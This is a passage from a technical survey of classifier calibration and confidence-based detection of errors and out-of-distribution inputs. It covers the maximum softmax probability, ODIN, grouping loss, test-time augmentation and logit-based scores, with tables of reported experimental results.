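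The table also shows that binning lowered ECE but worsened the Brier score. The contrast was sharpest on two-class tabular data, where, of 20 methods, histogram binning with equal-count bins improved ECE the most and had the worst change in Brier score. ECE computed with bins favours methods that also use bins.

Binning one class at a time can fail completely when there are many classes. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the images. Sorting all images by their probability for one class and splitting them into ten equal bins puts a tenth of the images in the top bin, and at most about 1% of those can belong to the class. No class can then receive a probability much above 0.01 before the final rescaling. In *CalArena*, this method cut ImageNet accuracy by 74 percentage points.

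Structured matrix scaling was too slow to run on ImageNet. Ensemble temperature scaling improved the Brier score most on ImageNet, by 0.0042 compared with 0.0032 for a single temperature. However, a single temperature improved NLL more. Recalibration also did little for some models that were already good. On multiclass tasks with advanced tabular models, the largest average improvement in Brier score was 0.0003.

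Berta and colleagues created both the benchmark and its winning method. They ran every method with fixed settings, which may have put those that benefit from tuning at a disadvantage. They published the data and code, so others can check the ranking.

### What no function of the outputs can do

Suppose a classifier gives many inputs exactly the same probabilities, with a confidence of 0.8. It is always right on half of these inputs and right 60% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.8, so it is calibrated on these inputs. A recalibration function returns the same output for the same probabilities, so it can't assign a confidence of 1.0 to the first group and 0.6 to the second.

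Under the single-term Brier score, the average penalty for answering 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Someone who could tell the halves apart would have a penalty of 0 on one and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the other, an average of 0.12. The difference, 0.04, is the grouping loss, the penalty for treating inputs with different true probabilities as if they were the same. The remaining 0.12 is irreducible because it comes from randomness in the labels. Together they make up the refinement error, which no recalibration function can reduce, as Berta and colleagues note. A recalibration function leaves this error unchanged if it keeps different outputs different, but can increase it if it merges them.

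How much a correction can fix depends on the information it uses. Two inputs with the same confidence may have different probabilities for the other classes, so a correction that uses all the class probabilities might distinguish them. The method of Joy and colleagues can also distinguish inputs whose class probabilities all match, because it uses the network's internal features.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability for each input, so Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate a lower bound. They put inputs with similar confidence into bins, divide each bin into regions according to the network's inner features, and compare accuracy between the regions. They choose the regions using half the data, measure accuracy on the other half, and subtract the differences expected from chance. They also correct for the binning,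 since pooling slightly different confidences inflates the estimate.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renderings of ImageNet's classes, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. Isotonic regression calibrated a ConvNeXt model on these images, but the model remained strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. A text classifier likewise had grouping loss on topics absent from its fine-tuning data but showed no sign of it on familiar topics. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value doesn't rule out grouping loss.

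## The maximum softmax probability as a detector

A classifier's confidence can help find bad answers even when it is wrong as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses it in three steps:

1. Run the trained network on the input and apply the softmax to its logits.
2. Take the largest probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP).
3. Flag the input if the MSP is below a threshold, and accept the network's answer otherwise.

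With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags the cat photograph from the first section, because its MSP is 0.84. The method needs no extra training and almost no extra computation, since the user already runs the network to get an answer.

### Setting the threshold

A user can set the threshold for detecting OOD inputs using familiar examples alone (Raina and Schmah, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*). With 1,000 held-out photographs, a threshold just above the 50th-lowest MSP accepts 95% of them. This requires no labels or OOD examples, but it doesn't show how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

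Choosing a threshold for catching errors requires labels, because the user has to see how many mistakes fall below each candidate value. A few labels may be enough. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, chose useful thresholds for language models with only 20 labelled questions.

Neither procedure uses the MSP as a probability, so an overconfident network can still be a good detector if its correct predictions have higher MSPs than its incorrect ones.

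### The 2016 experiments

For error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel divided each test set into inputs that the network classified correctly and inputs that it got wrong, and measured how well the MSP separated the two groups. They used a wide ResNet for the CIFAR photographs and a small three-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The text classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive, sorted articles by subject, or labelled each word with its part of speech. All figures are percentages:

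| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7 | 97 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 93 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 66 |
| Film reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 74 |
| Messages from 15 newsgroups | 7.3 | 89 | 53 |
| Parts of speech, newswire | 3.7 | 96 | 71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6 | 89 | 69 |

They included the last column as a warning against reading the MSP as a probability. The column is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks, because even a calibrated network can be confident in wrong answers. For example, a network that gave every answer a confidence of 95% and was right 95% of the time would be calibrated, and the mean confidence of its wrong answers would also be 95%. The column does show that a prediction with a fairly high MSP can still be wrong.

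For OOD detection, they mixed the familiar test set with inputs from another source. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with this reuse of existing datasets, which made detectors easier to compare. The results, again in percent, include:

| Familiar data | OOD data | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD data |
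|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST digits | Other handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
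| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 64 |

The MNIST network gave images of random noise a mean confidence of 91%, even though none of the classes fits such images. The AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

The noise results also show that detection depends on both the familiar inputs and the strange ones. Both CIFAR networks had a mean confidence of 77% on noise, but AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. This is probably because the CIFAR-100 network was less confident on its own test images, a fifth of which it got wrong.

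The speech recognizer assigns each short slice of audio either a speech sound or a "blank" symbol, which stands for no output. It predicts blanks most of the time with high confidence, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the blank's logit before applying the softmax. With that change, the MSP separated clean recordings from ones with added background noise, such as cars or a restaurant, with an AUROC of 98% to 100%.

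### What made some cases hard

The worst result, 61% for newswire against weblogs, came from a network that labels parts of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are. The network also labels one word at a time, so the detector had to classify each word, using its context, as newswire or weblog. An ordinary noun in an ordinary sentence gives little indication of its source, and the network's mean confidence on weblog words was 93%. The five held-out newsgroups were a similar case, because they covered new subjects in the same kind of writing.

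A second speech experiment gives a more general explanation, which is that there is little reason for the MSP to fall when an input is unfamiliar but no harder to classify. In the first experiment, background noise had more than doubled the recognizer's errors, and the MSP detected the noise because it made the sounds hard to classify. The researchers then tried another network that coped well with noise, making errors on 29.7% of ordinary audio slices and 30.4% of distorted ones. With this network, the MSP detected distortion much less well, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise.

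Hendrycks and Gimpel also proposed a detector that does not depend on inputs being hard to classify. They added a decoder that reconstructs the input from the network's inner layers, then trained a component called the abnormality module to tell clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. On the noise-resistant speech network, this raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, even though the training and test distortions differed. On MNIST, the average rose from 93% to 100%. Unlike the MSP, the module requires additional training and access to the inner layers.

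### When one score serves two purposes

The MSP can help detect both errors and OOD inputs because both tend to receive lower confidence than correct answers on familiar inputs. Someone who only wants to avoid acting on bad answers can reject both groups without telling them apart. But the usual OOD test counts a misclassified familiar input as one the detector should accept.

Suppose a classifier receives 100 familiar photographs and 100 OOD ones, and gets 80 of the familiar ones right. The MSP is 0.9 for the right answers, 0.5 for the wrong ones and 0.6 for the OOD photographs. A threshold of 0.7 accepts exactly the 80 right answers, which is ideal, but the AUROC for OOD detection is only 80%. A second score gives every familiar photograph 0.9 and every OOD photograph 0.6. Its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%, but at the same threshold it also accepts the 20 wrong answers.

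*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) shows this conflict in a ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with photographs from the nature website iNaturalist as OOD inputs. The energy score, a later method based on the logits' overall size, beat the MSP at OOD detection, but it separated OOD inputs from correctly classified familiar photographs no better than the MSP did. Its advantage came from giving misclassified familiar photographs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which made it worse at finding mistakes.

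A softmax output does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which matters when the user needs to know why the score is low. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7. That digit might receive the same output as a photograph of a shoe. Checking where the digit came from could settle what it is, but the only way to deal with the shoe is to keep such pictures away from the classifier.

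*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a test of this kind, which added 60,000 ambiguous digits to the MNIST training set. Networks trained on the mixture were still uncertain about such digits, regardless of architecture. This uncertainty was appropriate, but an OOD detector based on it would flag inputs that closely resemble tens of thousands of training examples. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), softmax scores distinguished ambiguous images from ordinary ones well, while scores based on distance from the training data detected OOD images but not ambiguous ones.

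One response is to use two scores with separate thresholds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, first reject inputs that an OOD score marks as unfamiliar, and then reject those with a low MSP. This helped considerably with far-OOD inputs but little with near-OOD ones. One of their two main measures uses whichever pair of thresholds does best on the test data, so two scores can't do worse than one on that measure. They could do worse for a user who has to fix both thresholds in advance.

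### Entropy, divergence and margin

The MSP ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account, and a detector based on it flags inputs whose entropy is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output from the uniform distribution, and found that its results closely tracked those of the MSP. With n classes, this divergence is ln n minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does.

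The margin is the gap between the two highest classes, measured in probabilities or in logits. With two classes, the MSP, entropy and both kinds of margin all rank inputs identically, because a single probability determines all of them. With three classes they can disagree:

| Probabilities for cat, dog and fox | MSP | Entropy | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
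| 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.28 |

The first photograph has lower entropy, which indicates more certainty, because one class has a probability near zero. The margin and the MSP both indicate more certainty for the second. Its margin is much larger because no other class has a probability close to that of "cat", but its MSP is only slightly higher.

If a classifier is fully calibrated, the MSP is the probability that its answer is right, and no other function of the same outputs can achieve a higher AUROC at detecting errors. Real classifiers are not fully calibrated, so another score may do better in practice. The argument also does not cover OOD inputs, for which the classifier has no right answer.

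Scores of this kind also depend on how much the network has learned. Raina and Schmah trained a small network on only 500 MNIST digits and used entropy to detect images from other datasets. AUROC was 52% for pictures of clothing and 15% for Omniglot characters, so the network was usually more certain about the characters than about digits. With 5,000 training digits, AUROC rose to 79% and 72%.

### Error detection with current models

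Recent comparisons still find the MSP hard to beat at finding errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, took four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to each of four image datasets. These are the average AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
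| MSP | 87.6 |
| Logit margin | 87.4 |
| Entropy | 87.0 |
| Largest logit | 80.4 |
| Energy | 78.4 |

Fitting a temperature first left the MSP's average at 87.6%. With vision transformers, the logit margin scored 89.5%, slightly above the MSP's 89.1%.

Kalita and Singh also tested whether it helps to check that an answer stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. A score that combined the stability of the label and of the confidence reached only 81.9% on the convolutional networks and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The changes moved the logits of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so the label changed mostly when the margin was already small. The check therefore largely duplicated the information in the margin, though it did help in some cases where the original confidence was misleading, such as images with added noise.

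Averaging confidence over altered copies of an image worked better than checking for disagreement. On 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9%. On 13 pretrained networks with a new last layer, the same averaging made no difference.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that the MSP achieved an AUROC of 85% to 88% with nine networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs. More accurate networks did not always have more informative confidences. For example, two versions of one vision transformer differed only in their fine-tuning, and the more accurate version (85.1% accuracy) had an AUROC of 86.5%, while the less accurate version (84.5%) had an AUROC of 87.8%.

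They then compared the MSP with 18 other existing scores on 77 altered or unusual versions of the ImageNet test, and gave detailed averages for three networks. On those three, none of the 18 beat the MSP's average AUROC by more than 0.02 percentage points. Their own method, CANARY, combines the MSP with the distance between an image's inner features and those of training images in the predicted class. It added 0.1 to 0.9 points to the MSP's average.

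Shin and Kim use geometry to explain why the MSP misses confident errors. In one transformer, 768 numbers describe each image just before the final layer. When these numbers change slightly, the MSP varies along only one direction and stays almost constant along the other 767. An image can therefore be unusual for its predicted class and still have a high MSP. Any single smooth score, including CANARY's, also varies along only one direction for small changes. The geometry shows that the MSP leaves out information, but only the experiments can show how much that information helps detect errors.

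The MSP can be unreliable even though it is hard to beat. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are unusually difficult for classifiers, its AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 55% for a ResNet to 72% for a large vision transformer.

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) describes the MSP as a strong baseline for vision-language models when they are accurate enough at the task, and a weak one when accuracy is low or the classes are very similar. In the paper's example, a model labels an American Eskimo dog as a Siberian husky with high confidence.

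*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for one version of CLIP, the MSP had an AUROC of 81% on ImageNet but only 63% on satellite images. The paper's own method, which also compares an image's inner features with those of labelled examples from the predicted class, raised these figures to 88% and 96%. But with another version of CLIP, the MSP did better on ImageNet-A, where the test images differ most from the labelled examples, with an AUROC of 76% against 69%.

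## ODIN: a high temperature and a changed input

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", scores an image by its largest softmax probability, as the MSP detector does. But it first makes a tiny change to the image, and it computes the softmax at a very high temperature. Liang and colleagues found that both steps tend to separate familiar images from OOD ones.

### The procedure

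The user first chooses a temperature T, a step size ε and a threshold. ODIN then processes each image in five steps:

1. Run the network on the image, divide the logits by T (usually 1,000) and apply the softmax. Call the largest probability S.
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the image, which has one entry per pixel value.
3. Add ε to every pixel value with a positive entry, and subtract ε from every pixel value with a negative one.
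4. Run the network on the changed image and compute the largest softmax probability at temperature T again.
5. Accept the image as familiar if this second score is above the threshold, and flag it otherwise.

In symbols, the changed image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

A typical ε is 0.0014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a third of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. ODIN uses the changed image only to decide whether to accept the input. The class label still comes from the original image, so ODIN doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. It adds one backward pass and one forward pass per image.

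Liang and colleagues adapted ODIN's change to the input from a method of attacking classifiers. An attacker who knows an image's true class can move every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that class's probability, until the network makes a mistake. ODIN instead raises the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it doesn't need the true class.

### Why a high temperature helps

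Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and trucks. For a familiar photograph of a cat, the cat logit is 2 above the dog logit and 10 above the truck logit. For an unfamiliar picture, the cat logit is 3 above both of the others. These are the largest softmax probabilities:

| T | Familiar photograph (gaps of 2 and 10) | Unfamiliar picture (gaps of 3 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
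| 2 | 0.728 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.403 |
| 1,000 | 0.3347 | 0.3340 |

At T = 1 the unfamiliar picture has the higher score, so no threshold can reject it and accept the photograph. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.45. At low temperatures the score depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, because a class whose logit is 10 below the highest adds almost nothing to the sum of exponentials. Raising the temperature makes the score depend on the gaps to all the other classes as well.

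To see this in general, let gᵢ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential gives

S = 1 / [exp(−g₁/T) + exp(−g₂/T) + … + exp(−g_N/T)],

where N is the number of classes and the top class has a gap of zero. If T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is approximately 1 − gᵢ/T + gᵢ²/(2T²), so

S ≈ 1 / [N − (N − 1)U₁/T + (N − 1)U₂/(2T²)].

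U₁ is the average gap between the top class and the others, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. As T grows, the term with U₂ shrinks faster than the term with U₁, so at high T the average gap determines which image scores higher. The average gap is 6 for the familiar photograph and 3 for the unfamiliar picture. At T = 1,000, the terms with U₁ are 0.012 and 0.006, while those with U₂ are about 0.00005 and 0.00001.

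Liang and colleagues checked whether real images follow this pattern, using a DenseNet (a network whose layers also receive the outputs of many earlier layers) trained on CIFAR-10. The average gap tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for OOD images. Among images with the same average gap, the CIFAR-10 images had larger squared gaps, which means their lower logits were more spread out. For one photograph of a dog, the cat logit was close to the dog logit and the vehicle logits were far below. For an OOD picture that also had one large logit, the others were close together. Because a larger U₂ lowers the score, this spread lowers the scores of familiar images at a moderate temperature, and a high temperature removes that effect.

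The exact temperature matters little once it is high enough. In the ODIN paper's experiments, raising the temperature above about 100 brought little further benefit. The paper also proves that, without changing the input, the detection error approaches a fixed value as the temperature grows.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that the same temperature makes the scores useless as probabilities, because they all lie close to one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, an average gap of 20 and T = 1,000, the confidence is about 0.10. The DenseNet classified 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it would be underconfident by about 85 percentage points. Someone who wants both a detector and calibrated probabilities can apply different temperatures to the same logits.

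### Why changing the input helps

The input step helps if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of OOD images. For a small ε, the step raises log S by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because each pixel value moves in the direction that raises the score.

If an image has only three pixel values, with gradient entries of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, a step of 0.01 raises log S by 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.008. A second image with the same original score but gradient entries half as large gains only 0.004, so the first image now ranks higher.

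Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradients than most of the OOD images, even among images with the same score. They observed this on particular networks and datasets, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it for others. They also found that too large a step made detection worse, probably because the approximation holds only for small changes.

### The 2017 experiments

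They tested ODIN on DenseNets and wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The OOD images included noise, scenes from the LSUN collection, and pictures from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They fitted the larger pictures to the networks' 32-by-32 format by either cropping a small patch or shrinking the whole picture. To get OOD images that closely resemble the training data, they also trained networks on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and tested them on the other 20. Here are some of the FPR95 values, in percent:

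| Training data | Network | OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | Gaussian noise | 95.4 | 0.2 |
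| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| 80 CIFAR-100 classes | DenseNet | The other 20 classes | 84.1 | 81.1 |

The gain depended on the network. On cropped TinyImageNet pictures, ODIN raised the CIFAR-10 DenseNet's AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%, but raised the wide ResNet's only from 92.9% to 94.2%.

ODIN helped least when the OOD images were most like the training images. For the 20 held-out classes, Liang and colleagues compared the network's logits for an apple, a class it was trained on, with those for a red pepper, a held-out class. The logits were very similar, and both sets had several classes close behind the top one, so the difference in gaps that ODIN relies on was mostly missing. The best settings for the held-out classes were a temperature of 1 and a step of only 0.0002, which make ODIN almost the same as the plain softmax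 score.

Like the MSP, ODIN's score reflects how hard a familiar image is to classify. With the threshold set to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the DenseNet correctly classified about 98.5% of the accepted images and 82% of the rejected ones. Most of its mistakes were therefore among the rejected images.

### Tuning on OOD images

ODIN had an advantage over the MSP in these experiments because Liang and colleagues tuned it separately for each source of OOD images. They held out 1,000 images from the source, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images. Someone deploying a classifier rarely has 1,000 examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

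They replied that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, and tested this by tuning on one source and measuring FPR95 on the others. When the CIFAR-10 DenseNet was tested on shrunk TinyImageNet pictures, FPR95 was 7.5% for six of the seven tuning sources and 14.9% for the seventh, cropped LSUN scenes. Both figures are far below the MSP's 40.7%.

That exception also indicates how much each part of ODIN contributes. In the main experiments, tuning on cropped LSUN had selected a temperature of 1,000 and no input step, so the 14.9% probably comes from the temperature alone. The temperature would then account for most of the improvement. Settings that were tuned on other sources and included an input step raised FPR95 on cropped LSUN itself from 8.1% to 13.8%.

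This test supports the reply only for sources similar to the seven tested, none of which closely resembled the training images. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the best step size varied more, from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and the best temperature was 1,000 for natural images but 1 for noise.

### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) avoid tuning on OOD images. They fix the temperature at 1,000, try six step sizes on familiar images only, without labels, and keep the step that gives these images the highest average score. They reason that a step which greatly raises familiar scores should also separate them from OOD scores, but the procedure doesn't check how much the same step raises OOD scores.

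This version without retraining had a higher AUROC than the MSP on all eight OOD sets with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, but a lower one on five of the eight with a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, including cropped TinyImageNet pictures (88.2% against 92.1%). The list of candidate steps may have been too coarse, since its smallest value was 0.0025 and Liang and colleagues had mostly chosen 0.0014 for their CIFAR-10 DenseNet. However, Hsu and colleagues allow users to halve the selected step.

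They also propose a new last layer, which computes each logit as hᵢ(x)/g(x). The divisor g(x) acts like a temperature that the network learns to set for each input, and either hᵢ(x) for the top class or g(x) can serve as the detection score. With this layer, AUROC on the cropped pictures rose to 98.7%. But the user has to retrain the classifier, so the method is no longer post-hoc.

Hsu and colleagues also examined what kind of unfamiliarity ODIN detects. They trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, a collection that also contains drawings. The OOD images differed from the training photographs in their classes, their style or both. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for the MSP and for ODIN with their way of choosing the step:

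| OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 |
| Sketches of the same classes | 75.5 | 80.7 |
| Quick drawings of the same classes | 78.8 | 96.4 |
| Quick drawings of new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 |

ODIN was much better than the MSP at detecting a change of style, but worse at detecting new objects in ordinary photographs. A user who wants the classifier to recognize a drawing of a known object would count many of the style changes ODIN detected as false alarms.

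### Later tests of the input step

Sun and Li (2021) found in *DICE* that the input step gave no further improvement on ImageNet, so they set it to zero and kept the temperature of 1,000. This reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from the MSP's 67.0% to 56.5%. Generalized ODIN, which retrains the network, reduced it only to 66.1%. It did better than ordinary ODIN on CIFAR-100 (52.9% against 58.1%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (34.3% against 24.6%).

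The step can also make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) added it to a different score on ImageNet, and average FPR95 rose by 4.6 percentage points to 41.8%. A step of any size made detection worse on three of the four OOD sets, while a small one helped slightly on the fourth. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the step improved OOD detection on images of house numbers, but not on images from LSUN, TinyImageNet or a third collection. Larger steps also made it harder to detect the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.

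Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, got less clear results on a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. They tried several networks, two temperatures and a range of steps. The highest AUROC, 82.2%, came with a step of 0.0024. But the lowest false-alarm rate came with no step, where a detector that caught 95% of the OOD images wrongly flagged 76.9% of the familiar ones. The two results come from different networks, and each is the best of many settings as scored on the OOD images themselves, so they are weak evidence of what the step contributes.

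ODIN may work better when it changes fewer pixels. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) describes a variant that alters only the most influential parts of the input. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, its average FPR95 was 67.5%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary ODIN.

Researchers who want to avoid tuning on OOD images sometimes keep the published settings, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014, but the choice of ε can still affect a study's conclusions. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses these settings and reports that one of its correlations for ODIN on ImageNet shrank steadily as ε grew, almost to zero at the largest value.

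### Checking whether an answer is stable

ODIN needs gradients to calculate a specific change for each image. Other methods make ordinary changes, such as a slight rotation or blur, and need only the network's outputs. One approach is to check whether the network's answer stays the same after the change.

Kalita and Singh, whose stability score detected errors less well than the MSP on ordinary images, also derived a limit on when changing an image can change the predicted class. A change to the image shifts the logits, and the length of that shift is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The predicted class can change only if the original gap between the top two logits is at most √2 times this length. For example, if the top logit falls by 1, the runner-up rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the length is √2, so only a gap of 2 or less can close.

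This makes it possible to identify stable answers without altering each new image. The user applies the changes to a set of unlabelled images, records √2 times the largest shift for each one, and finds the threshold that about 95% of the recorded values do not exceed. A new image from the same distribution counts as stable if its logit gap is above this threshold. The chance that an image counts as stable but its predicted label still changes is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the actual rate averaged 0.02%. The method is conservative, and on average only 23% of images counted as stable. The networks were right on 98.9% of these and on 82.6% of the rest.

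Kalita and Singh tested the stability score for OOD detection on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Its AUROC was 84.1% for house numbers and 84.4% for CIFAR-100 images, compared with 89.0% and 85.3% for the MSP. When the score used only a small amount of added noise instead of all six kinds of change, its AUROC for house numbers rose to 91.0%.

Stability was more useful when something had distorted the confidence. On noisy images, comparing the outputs before and after a blur detected errors with an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the logit gap. The blur removes some of the noise, so an answer that depended on the noise tends to change. When attackers altered images to make the networks confidently wrong, the stability score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for the MSP.

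An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but fewer of the attacks then change the network's answer. In tests with a larger permitted change, attackers who also tried to keep the answer stable reduced the detector's AUROC from 81% to 9%, but the share of their attacks that changed the network's answer fell from 98% to 6%.

### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation runs the network on several altered copies of an input and combines the outputs, usually by averaging the probabilities. If the alterations leave the true class unchanged and the network handles the copies about as well as the original, averaging helps by reducing the influence of accidental details.

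Averaging a network's predictions over altered copies of an input can greatly reduce accuracy if the network handles those copies badly. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested four kinds of model on three sets of small medical images (28 by 28 pixels). Averaging over 50 copies, altered by changes such as flips, rotations, crops and blur, reduced accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and image set. An 18-layer ResNet's accuracy on images of bowel tissue fell from 87.0% to 55.4%.

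Replacing the original image with a single altered copy caused drops of up to 43 percentage points, and adding more copies recovered only part of the loss. Averaging should have removed more of the errors if they had been random. Medeiros attributes the drop mainly to batch normalization, which used statistics from unaltered training images, and to the low resolution, at which even a slight rotation changes many pixels. Including the original image helped when there were few copies, but its influence shrank as more were added.

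The effect on calibration varied. ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.136 for a small network on blood cells and fell from 0.196 to 0.039 for the ResNet on skin lesions. Accuracy improved only for the skin-lesion ResNet, by 1.6 points.

A user with labelled examples can learn how much weight to give each alteration. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, did this for two classifiers of CT scans, using only their output probabilities. They made 18 altered copies of each scan, with six kinds of change at three strengths. Their method, DualTTA, learns a weight for each copy and blends the weighted average with the original output. These are the ECEs:

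| Method | Blood clots in the lungs | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| Equal average | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest probability for each class | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.029 |

Combining the copies by taking the highest probability for each class made calibration much worse on both tasks, and averaging them with equal weights helped on only one. For bleeding, temperature scaling did almost as well as DualTTA. Like DualTTA, it needs only the output probabilities, but it takes a single run of the classifier per scan.

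The large improvement for blood clots is less impressive than it looks because the classifier was weak, with an AUROC of about 65%. About 24% of the scans showed a clot. If the test scans had the same share, predicting a 24% chance of a clot for every patient would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly the same as DualTTA's 0.185. Averaging made the probabilities less misleading but did not help the classifier tell which patients had a clot.

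## Detection scores from raw logits

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the MSP, entropy and margin unchanged, but it shifts the logarithm of the summed exponentials by that amount. For example, adding 10 to the logits 4, 2 and 1 raises the logarithm from 4.17 to 14.17. A detector with the raw logits can use this overall level, which helps when a network gives familiar inputs larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

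### The maximum logit

The simplest score of this kind is the largest logit itself, which rises from 4 to 14 in this example. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. If a photograph could show either of two similar dog breeds, the classifier divides the probability between them, and the MSP is low even though dogs are familiar. Here is an invented case with two breeds and a truck as the classes:

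| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog of uncertain breed | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |
| Unfamiliar object | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 4 | 4.17 |

The MSP ranks the unfamiliar object above the dog, while the other two scores put them in the right order.

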